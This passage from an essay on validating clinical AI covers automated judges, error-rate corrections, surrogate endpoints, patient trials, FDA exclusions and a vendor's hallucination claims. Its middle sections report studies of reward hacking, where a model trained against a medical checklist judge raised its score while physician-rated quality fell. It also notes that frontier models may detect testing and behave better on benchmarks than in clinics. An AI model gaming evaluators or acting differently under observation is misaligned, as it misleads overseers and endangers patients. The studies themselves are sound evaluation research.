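An automated score can also be wrong because the test cases were in the model's training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan and Li, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities to compare each model's results on cases from before and after its training data ends. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on the later cases. Such leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because medical knowledge also changes and a model cannot follow a guideline published after its training.

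*MetaHarmonizer* reports that five leading models matched biomedical data labels to a standard vocabulary with 83% to 90% accuracy, 10 to 24 points better than purpose-built software. The advantage vanished when the researchers rewrote the vocabulary so that the models could no longer rely on memorised names.

A manufacturer can check whether test data leaked into a model's training data but can't easily rule it out. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* tested for leakage by giving models the first half of an exam question and having them write the second half. OpenAI's models reproduced little of the text, but a model may have trained on a question it can't reproduce. Leakage can also affect automated judges: if a judge's underlying model trained on a public dataset and its labels, its agreement with clinicians on that dataset will be too high. Some frontier models show signs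 of detecting when someone is testing them, so a device built on one might behave better on a benchmark than in a clinic.

A company can also tune a product to the score without ever seeing the test cases. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it each time a judge ticked an item on a medical checklist. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

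The checklist added up points, so the model could miss the decision that mattered most and make up the points with easy advice. In one emergency case, the instruction to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the answer. Giving credit only when the answer met a whole group of related criteria raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so these figures are not clinicians' own judgments.

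*ConRub-Med* (2026) found a similar pattern: yes/no marking let longer answers earn more credit even though some of the added content might be unsupported. A better judge solves part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions and used three stronger models to check each new credit the training judge awarded. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. Even with the stronger training judge, judges that did not use the checklist preferred the untrained model.

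These were small models that researchers trained hard against a single score, so commercial products will probably not decline as much. However, Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that even without training, a team fits its product to the judge when it tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. They cite a prompt that reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The same prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

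Testing several prompts and choosing the one with the best score makes a product look safer even if the prompts are all equally good. Suppose a company writes 20 prompts, and a judge would flag 3.77% of the drafts from each. If the company tests each prompt on its own 500 drafts, the lowest flag rate will probably be a little over 2%. Retesting the winning prompt on new drafts would avoid this error, but it would not remove any bias the judge has toward that prompt's style.

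### Text that misleads the judge

The wording of a product's output, or of the patient's record that the judge often reads too, can influence the judge's verdict. This probably happens by accident more often than through the deliberate manipulation that Garcia and colleagues warn about. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly awarded credits and found that the judges had accepted partial answers in 36% of cases, treated something unstated as present in 35%, and accepted text only roughly on topic in 29%. A judge with the rubric item "Does the plan give a dose for every new drug?" might pass a summary that gives a dose for only two of three new drugs.

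### From flags to an error rate

Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 AI discharge summaries, 100 of which (1%) contain a serious error, and checks them with a judge that has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, much better than most of the judges above.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 80 | 297 | 377 |
| Judge passes | 20 | 9,603 | 9,623 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

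The judge's reported error rate is 3.77%, nearly four times the true rate, and only about one flag in five is a real error. The false alarms also hide real changes, so a figure that is too high does not reliably err on the side of caution. If the number of serious errors doubled to 200, the reported rate would rise only from 3.77% to 4.54%. If instead an update to the judge lowered its specificity from 97% to 96%, the reported rate would rise more, from 3.77% to 4.76%, with no change in the summaries.

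### Correcting the reported rate

If the hospital knows how accurate the judge is, it can work backwards. The reported rate is made up of the real errors that the judge catches and the good summaries that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

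true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the hospital this is (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0077 / 0.77, which is exactly 1%.

The estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the hospital believed the specificity was 98%, the same 377 flags would give an estimated true error rate of 2.3%. At 96.5%, they would give 0.35%, and below about 96.2% the formula gives a negative rate.

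Few hospitals will know the specificity this precisely. If clinicians checked 500 good summaries and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 15, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 95% to 98%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. Narrowing the confidence interval to half a percentage point either side would take about 4,500 good summaries. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 70% instead of 80% only raises the estimated error rate from 1% to 1.15%.

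This also causes trouble in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, and measured its sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. Even if no comments matched, false alarms would produce a reported match rate of 3.2%, so the researchers had to treat any lower rate as zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity in one test from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

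*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The judge from Fox and colleagues is an extreme case, since it flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of intact ones. The formula would divide by the difference between those rates, 0.018, which would multiply any error in the reported rate by more than fifty.

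### How a judge can rank two products the wrong way round

The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every product. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that, if this is true, developers could in principle measure a judge's accuracy once and reuse the figures for other models. But there is little reason to expect equal accuracy on clinical products that fail in different ways.

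Suppose a buyer uses an automated judge to compare two products, and its specificity is 99% for both. Product A makes serious errors in 2% of its summaries, but they are subtle, such as omitting a follow-up test, and the judge catches only 40% of them. Product B makes serious errors in 1%, but they are obvious, such as listing a drug the patient never took, and the judge catches 90%.

| | True error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
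|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 2% | 0.80% | 0.98% | 1.78% |
| Product B | 1% | 0.90% | 0.99% | 1.89% |

The buyer would choose A, which makes twice as many serious errors. Correcting both rates with the same sensitivity would not change that choice, because B's corrected rate would still be higher. At an assumed sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rates would be 0.99% for A and 1.13% for B. The buyer would need the judge's sensitivity for each product separately, and Kim and colleagues recommend measuring it for every pairing of judge and model. To measure it, clinicians would have to find a reasonable number of each product's own errors.

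Product A scores better here only because of the kind of error it makes. A company that tuned its product to this judge would make it more like A, because removing obvious errors improves the score more than removing subtle ones.

### High agreement and zero errors

If clinicians find errors in 1% of summaries, a judge that never flags anything agrees with them on 99%, which would meet the 95% target in Innolitics' proposal. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which here is also 99%, so the judge's kappa is (0.99 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99), or zero.

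Less extreme versions of this happen with real judges. In the paediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, the judges agreed with physicians on a graded scale of safety. But when asked for a simple pass or fail, the same judges passed 89% to 100% of answers physicians had rated unsafe.

A system can make serious errors even if a sample of its output contains none. Suppose clinicians check 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors. If the true rate were 0.1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.999^3,000), so the data cannot rule out a rate of about 0.1%. At a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year, that rate would mean about ten serious errors. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

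That limit assumes that the checker catches every error. It would rise to 0.125% if the checker caught 80% of errors and raised no false alarms, and to 0.27% if it caught only 37%, like the best omission detector that Fox and colleagues built.

A language-model judge that reports no errors may be missing them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects. The judge's written comments often mentioned such problems, but none of its three scoring categories covered them, and the pass/fail check didn't use its scores anyway. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true error rate here, because a reported rate of zero carries no information about it.

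### Adding a sample that clinicians have reviewed

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's error rate without requiring its sensitivity and specificity. The judge scores all 10,000 summaries, clinicians review a random sample, and the hospital uses the sample to estimate how far the judge's rate is off. In the example, the judge's error rate is 3.77%. In the sample, the error rate clinicians find will on average be 2.77 points lower than the judge's. Subtracting that difference gives 1%.

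This gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random and the clinicians' verdicts are correct. The remaining question is how precise it is, which statisticians measure with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. With 500 reviews, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' 500 reviews alone | 0.45 points |
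| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.81 points |
| Optimally weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.41 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with the judge's accuracy estimated from the same 500 reviews | about 1.0 points |

The figure for the plain version follows from the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). That version is almost twice as imprecise as using the reviews alone. A random 500 summaries will contain about five serious errors, and chance will typically move that number by about two. They will also contain about 16 disagreements between the judge and the clinicians (roughly 15 false alarms and one missed error), and chance will typically move that number by about four. The plain method relies on the disagreements, so it has the larger uncertainty.

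The weighted version, PPI++, fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number, usually between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. At 0 the hospital uses only the clinicians' reviews, and at 1 the result is the same as with the unweighted method. The best value here is about 0.2, which suggests that this judge's scores are of limited value. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of studies that apply these methods to AI evaluation.

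The hospital could get the same improvement, from 0.45 to 0.41 points, by having clinicians review about 90 more summaries. At five minutes each, that would take less than eight hours, so the judge's reading of all 10,000 summaries saves about one working day of human review. Even this is optimistic, because the hospital has to estimate the best weight from a sample with only about five errors. Choosing which summaries clinicians read, instead of sampling at random, can get more out of the same review time.

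The judge adds so little because its false alarms outnumber the real errors almost four to one, so its flags are a poor guide to where the errors are. It would add much more if, for example, the problem were common. If 30% of summaries had some minor omission, and a judge had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for it, weighting would cut the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.2, a reduction that would otherwise take more than 1,000 extra reviews. The omission detectors tested so far are far less accurate than that.

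The other situation is when false alarms are extremely rare. If the judge in the example had 99.9% specificity, the standard error for serious errors would fall to 0.25 points, again about the same gain as 1,000 extra reviews. A language model that reads whole summaries is unlikely to reach that specificity. Ordinary software that compares each dose in the summary with the prescription might, though it would only measure dosing errors.

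## Do good scores predict good outcomes for patients?

A good score is weak evidence that patients will do well. When researchers have measured how generative AI affects its users or their patients, the benefits have been much smaller than the AI's performance on its own would suggest. How people use the output seems to explain much of the gap.

### What a surrogate has to prove

When a regulator relies on an automated score, it treats the score as a surrogate endpoint. Drug regulators have relied on surrogates for decades, and statisticians have worked out what a measure must do to earn that role. Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed the best-known test in 1989. It has four conditions:

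- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the patient outcome.
- Patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who didn't.

The last condition can be written as P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

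For the discharge-summary tool, the "treatment" is using the tool instead of having doctors write from scratch, and the surrogate is the judge's verdict on each summary. The first condition is easy to check. The third is plausible, though sicker patients have longer and more complicated records, so bad summaries and bad outcomes could occur together even if the summaries did no harm. The fourth would fail if, for example, doctors stopped reading the record closely once they had a draft. A patient with an AI summary could then do worse than a patient whose doctor-written summary got the same verdict.

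The second condition is a problem for anyone hoping to avoid trials, because someone must measure patient outcomes at least once before the surrogate can replace them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of good scores that did not predict good outcomes. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats. The trial's main comparison included only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so everyone in it had a good score. The researchers randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths, probably by provoking more dangerous heart rhythms.

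Software that writes summaries is unlikely to fail so badly, but the trial's lesson applies to any product that can affect patients in ways its score doesn't measure.

### From a wrong draft to a harmed patient

A serious error in a draft harms a patient only if the doctor who signs the draft misses the error, someone acts on it, and the action causes an injury. A pass rate for raw drafts measures only the quality of the drafts, not these later steps.

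Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a hospital's 10,000 AI summaries contain a serious error. The signing doctors catch 70, and the other 30 reach family doctors, who act on 15 of them, harming five patients. The manufacturer then releases a better model that makes only 50 serious errors. Because they now see fewer mistakes, the signing doctors might check less carefully and catch 40% instead of 70%. In that case, 30 errors would still reach family doctors and five patients would still be harmed, even though the automated score would correctly show that the error rate had halved.

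A poor score can also exaggerate the danger if a product makes many errors that are so obvious that every doctor fixes them. The later steps therefore need their own evidence, which has to come from studying people.

### Chatbots and the public

The best evidence on those steps comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. There were ten scenarios, and each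 of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

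| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model names one while talking to a real user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in the user's final answer (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

Some of the loss occurred because users left out information the models needed. This happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

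People also had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the chatbots' answers. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The table can also be used as a small test of whether models with better scores serve their users better. Command R+ performed worst of the three models when tested alone. In conversations with real users, it was the best at mentioning a relevant condition, but its users' written answers were the worst. Three models with overlapping confidence intervals can't settle the question, but a buyer who ranked them by their solo scores would have learned little about how they performed in conversations.

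Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

They also replaced the human participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users did much better than real ones, choosing the right action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were also oddly uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right action either in all ten runs or in none. For the choice of action, a simulated score 10 points higher went with a human score only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship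 between the two scores.

This study has limits too. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score better, though they aren't sure the gains will reach users. The participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. I would be surprised if the gap had vanished with current models, but its size today is unknown.

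Developers still test with simulated patients because they are cheap and always available. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a language model teaches a simulated patient what to do after leaving hospital, and a language-model judge scores the lesson. Its developers suggest using it as a screening step before any test with real patients, which seems about right given Bean and colleagues' results. A tool that gives a simulated patient unsafe advice shouldn't be used with real ones, but passing is weak evidence that real patients would understand. *DischargeBench* also leaves out patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions, who may be the most likely to misunderstand.

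Professionals can also fail to benefit from good advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, yet radiologists with its help did no better than those without it. In another experiment, doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than both groups.

### A trial with patients in Kenya

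Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult that automatically offers advice on diagnosis and treatment based on what the clinician types into the record. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits, physicians who rated the care found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

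If those ratings are a good surrogate for patient outcomes, patients should also recover better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, it is one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

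The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction probably because the balance of AI and control patients varied between clinics. One clinic, for instance, had 1,088 AI patients and 401 controls, while another had 90 and 585.

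The trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They call any benefit "probably modest", which may understate it. About 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure, so five fewer would be a reduction of about a quarter. A trial would need around 22,000 patients to reliably detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more to account for similar results among patients of the same clinician.

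The expert ratings were much more favourable. Reviewers who read the records of 2,000 visits found that clinicians with AI had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Yet the trial found no clear difference in whether patients got the right antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real differences. Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care, since reviewers judged care by reading the notes and clinicians with AI wrote fuller ones.

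Some of the benefit was also lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. AI Consult raised a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 72%. An automated judge that scored only the advice could fairly have given it a high mark.

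A 14-day outcome can miss real benefits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a Penda clinician who, after the trial had ended, heard a sign of a possible defect in a baby's heart. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the AI tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If the clinician had sent the baby home, the consequences might well have taken more than two weeks to appear.

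The quality ratings in Kenya came from clinicians reading real records, which is the standard that automated judges try to imitate. Even these ratings have not yet passed Prentice's test, though the Kenya result doesn't prove that quality ratings fail as surrogates.

### AI note-taking tools

The randomised trials of ambient documentation tools, or AI scribes, have mostly measured effects on clinicians. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to usual care, and its main measure was the time they spent writing notes. A trial at the University of Wisconsin, with 66 clinicians, focused on burnout. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a Japanese pilot trial in which documentation was better when a language model drafted the notes and clinicians checked them than when clinicians wrote the notes alone.

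Saving doctors time is a good reason to buy a scribe, and less tired doctors may well make fewer mistakes. But a scribe could save time while occasionally leaving an allergy out of the record, and neither American trial's main measure would detect the omission. The patient might be harmed months later, when a different doctor prescribes a drug they are allergic to.

### Simulated cases

Some of the most impressive results for clinical AI involve no patients. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had outperformed physicians in a study in *Science*. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks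 and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The study's preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and reveals each finding only on request. When someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

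In the preprint, another language model, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric that physicians wrote. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'.

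The judge may have favoured the best version of the system, since both ran on o3 and *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, 2026) reports that models tend to favour others of the same lineage. However, five disputed verdicts in 112 are too few to explain the large gap between the AI and the doctors. The study is good evidence that the AI is better than generalist doctors at solving written cases.

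The result is much weaker evidence about care. Nori and colleagues point out that none of the journal's cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. In an emergency department, where many people with chest pain have nothing seriously wrong, such false positives could lead to many needless scans. The doctors in the preprint were also all generalists. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the published study, notes that the comparison left out the specialists or teams who would normally handle such cases.

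The Gatekeeper also gives much better information than most patients, because it understands every question and answers accurately in clinical language. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King of Microsoft AI criticising older exam-style tests: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". Microsoft's test fixes that problem, but its simulated patient never forgets a symptom, whereas over half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely began with missing information.

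Testing AI on real records helps to some extent. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* study, by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, that included past cases from the emergency department. An OpenAI model correctly suspected that lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained one patient's heart inflammation. It worked from real, untidy notes. But the hospital had already treated the patient, so the study couldn't show whether the suggestion would have changed anything.

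Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at the same Boston hospital. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Replacing the Gatekeeper with real patients would be a big improvement, but the study would still compare one opinion with another, without measuring whether anyone's health improved.

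### What a complete link looks like

Breast screening is a better example of how to connect a score to an outcome, although the AI isn't generative. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned the mammograms of about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and AI caused no more false alarms.

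Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. If the extra cancers that AI finds are dangerous, finding them early should reduce the number of interval cancers. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, and it did. It is still unknown whether the higher detection rate saves lives, because interval cancers are only a surrogate for deaths.

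For discharge summaries, a suitable outcome to measure would be a problem that appears after the patient goes home and that a correct summary would have prevented, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist finds or a scan that nobody booked. A hospital could count these problems for patients with AI summaries and patients with doctors' summaries, then check whether the group whose summaries got better automated scores had fewer of them.

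One comparison of this kind would not be enough to validate the score in general. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate only through many trials of different drugs. To see whether larger gains in an automated score go with larger gains for patients, researchers would need results from perhaps ten or more products or hospitals. The Kenyan trial provides one such result, because it tested a single product against usual care. Bean and colleagues' study provides three, but with made-up patients.

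### Are trials too slow?

Manufacturers can reply that trials take too long for software that changes every few months. Agweyu and colleagues partly agree, writing that their results are tied to one version of the model and should serve as a benchmark for its time. The version of GPT-4o they tested was more than a year old when their paper came out in the summer of 2026.

But the trial itself was quick. The researchers enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks and followed each for 14 days. Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 responses in under eight weeks in 2024, and their paper appeared in 2026. Most of the delay in both cases came from analysis, writing and peer review. A manufacturer that sends its results straight to a regulator could skip much of that. It couldn't run a three-month trial for every update, but it might manage one for each major version.

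Findings about how people use a tool may also stay relevant longer than findings about the model. On its own, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99% of cases, so a newer model could hardly improve on that. A model that asks better questions and gives clearer answers might help, but that would have to be tested with people again.

The argument about rare harms is stronger. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. A trial would need about 110,000 patients to detect a fall in such events from 0.4% to 0.3%, which is consistent with Agweyu and colleagues' estimate of more than 100,000.

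A trial that used readmissions to measure the harm from the discharge-summary tool's errors would be too large to run. Suppose the errors harm five patients in 10,000, all five are readmitted to hospital, and 15% of all patients are readmitted anyway. The trial would need about 16 million patients to detect the effect of removing every one of those errors. A regulator that insisted on such a trial would in effect ban the tool without learning whether it was dangerous.

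However, researchers can study the middle of the chain with far fewer people, because the events there are common. Suppose they plant serious errors in drafts and ask doctors to review the drafts as usual. If doctors catch 70% of the errors with one version of the tool and 50% with another, about 90 planted errors per version would be enough to detect the difference. The study would take a few days, and a manufacturer could repeat it whenever the model or the editing screen changed. It would show how many errors get past the doctor, but it wouldn't measure harm to patients.

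The strength of this reply therefore depends on what the tool is used for. For a tool that rewords appointment letters or suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy, the worst likely outcome is mild, and a trial would cost more than its result is worth. An automated score and a small test with users seem enough for such tools.

The argument that trials are too difficult to run is weakest for a chatbot that tells people whether their chest pain needs an ambulance. A wrong answer can kill, and people act on it within minutes, so a randomised study of what they decide needs only a few hundred responses per group and a few weeks. Bean and colleagues' study is close to a template for such a trial. A company that offered only a benchmark score for this kind of product could not plausibly claim that a trial was too difficult.

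When software prescribes without a clinician, its output goes straight to the patient, so an accurate score should predict harm better than it does for a draft that a clinician reviews. But nobody is there to catch a mistake, so a regulator would want to know about errors far rarer than any benchmark of a few thousand cases can detect.

Discharge summaries fall in between, with harm that can be severe but is rare and slow to appear. Drug regulation has a precedent for this. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets companies sell some drugs for serious conditions if the drugs improve a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the companies must then run trials to confirm it. Regulators could allow a summary tool into hospitals in a similar way, based on its scores and a test of whether doctors catch its errors, as long as someone then tracks what happens to patients.

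## How do hospitals use automated scores when they buy AI?

In the United States, a hospital is often the only organisation that checks a vendor's accuracy figure before an AI tool starts writing in patients' records. The few purchases that outsiders have examined suggest that this check can be minimal.

### Software that US law leaves to the buyer

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) covers four of them:

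- administrative support, such as billing and appointment schedules
- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the software has nothing to do with a disease
- electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart
- storing or displaying test results and professionals' findings without interpreting them.

A fifth exclusion covers some software that helps health professionals make decisions.

A note-taking tool fits best under the patient-record exclusion. The exclusion requires that health professionals create or review the records, that the software belong to a certified record system, and that it not analyse the records in order to diagnose or treat. But the FDA's *Is the Software Function Intended to Serve as Electronic Patient Records?* says the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that fails only the certification condition. The law applies to each function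 separately, so one product can have some functions that are excluded and others that aren't. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that if a transcription tool also suggests diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those suggestions.

The discharge-summary tool from the earlier example writes new text, so its maker would probably rely on the decision-support exclusion instead. The FDA interprets that exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The software must meet four criteria:

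- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The tool seems to qualify. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" among the functions that can meet the third criterion. One of its examples is software that gathers possible medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a professional assemble discharge papers.

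Small differences in design can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules. If software turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a recommended diagnosis, the FDA does not intend to enforce those rules. If the same software also analyses the scan, it is a device, which is why Aidoc and Harrison.ai need authorisation for their draft reports. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, although the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

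To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, what data they used and what their clinical studies found. A hospital could reasonably ask for this description. But vendors can use other approaches, and the FDA does not review a product before sale if it qualifies for the exclusion. The exclusion does not cover urgent decisions, because the FDA recognises that people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when rushed. Signing a discharge summary probably isn't urgent in this sense, although a doctor at the end of a shift may have just as little time to check it.

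The FDA can regulate excluded software if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Until then, vendors have good reason to keep their products excluded.

### The hallucination rates that Pieces advertised

On 18 September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries.

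According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces Technologies claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, two equal limits. In an earlier press release, the company had put the severe rate below 0.1%, a limit 100 times higher, and said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. If the rates are per summary, the earlier limit would allow up to 5,400 severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries, and the later one would allow 54. The software may have improved, or the company may have changed how it counted, but a hospital could not tell which without knowing how the company calculated the rates.

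The press release also compared the 0.1% with studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records contained serious errors. But Pieces had written a million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If 0.1% of summaries had a severe hallucination, up to 1.4% of patients would have at least one, which is 14 times the advertised figure but still well below 10%.

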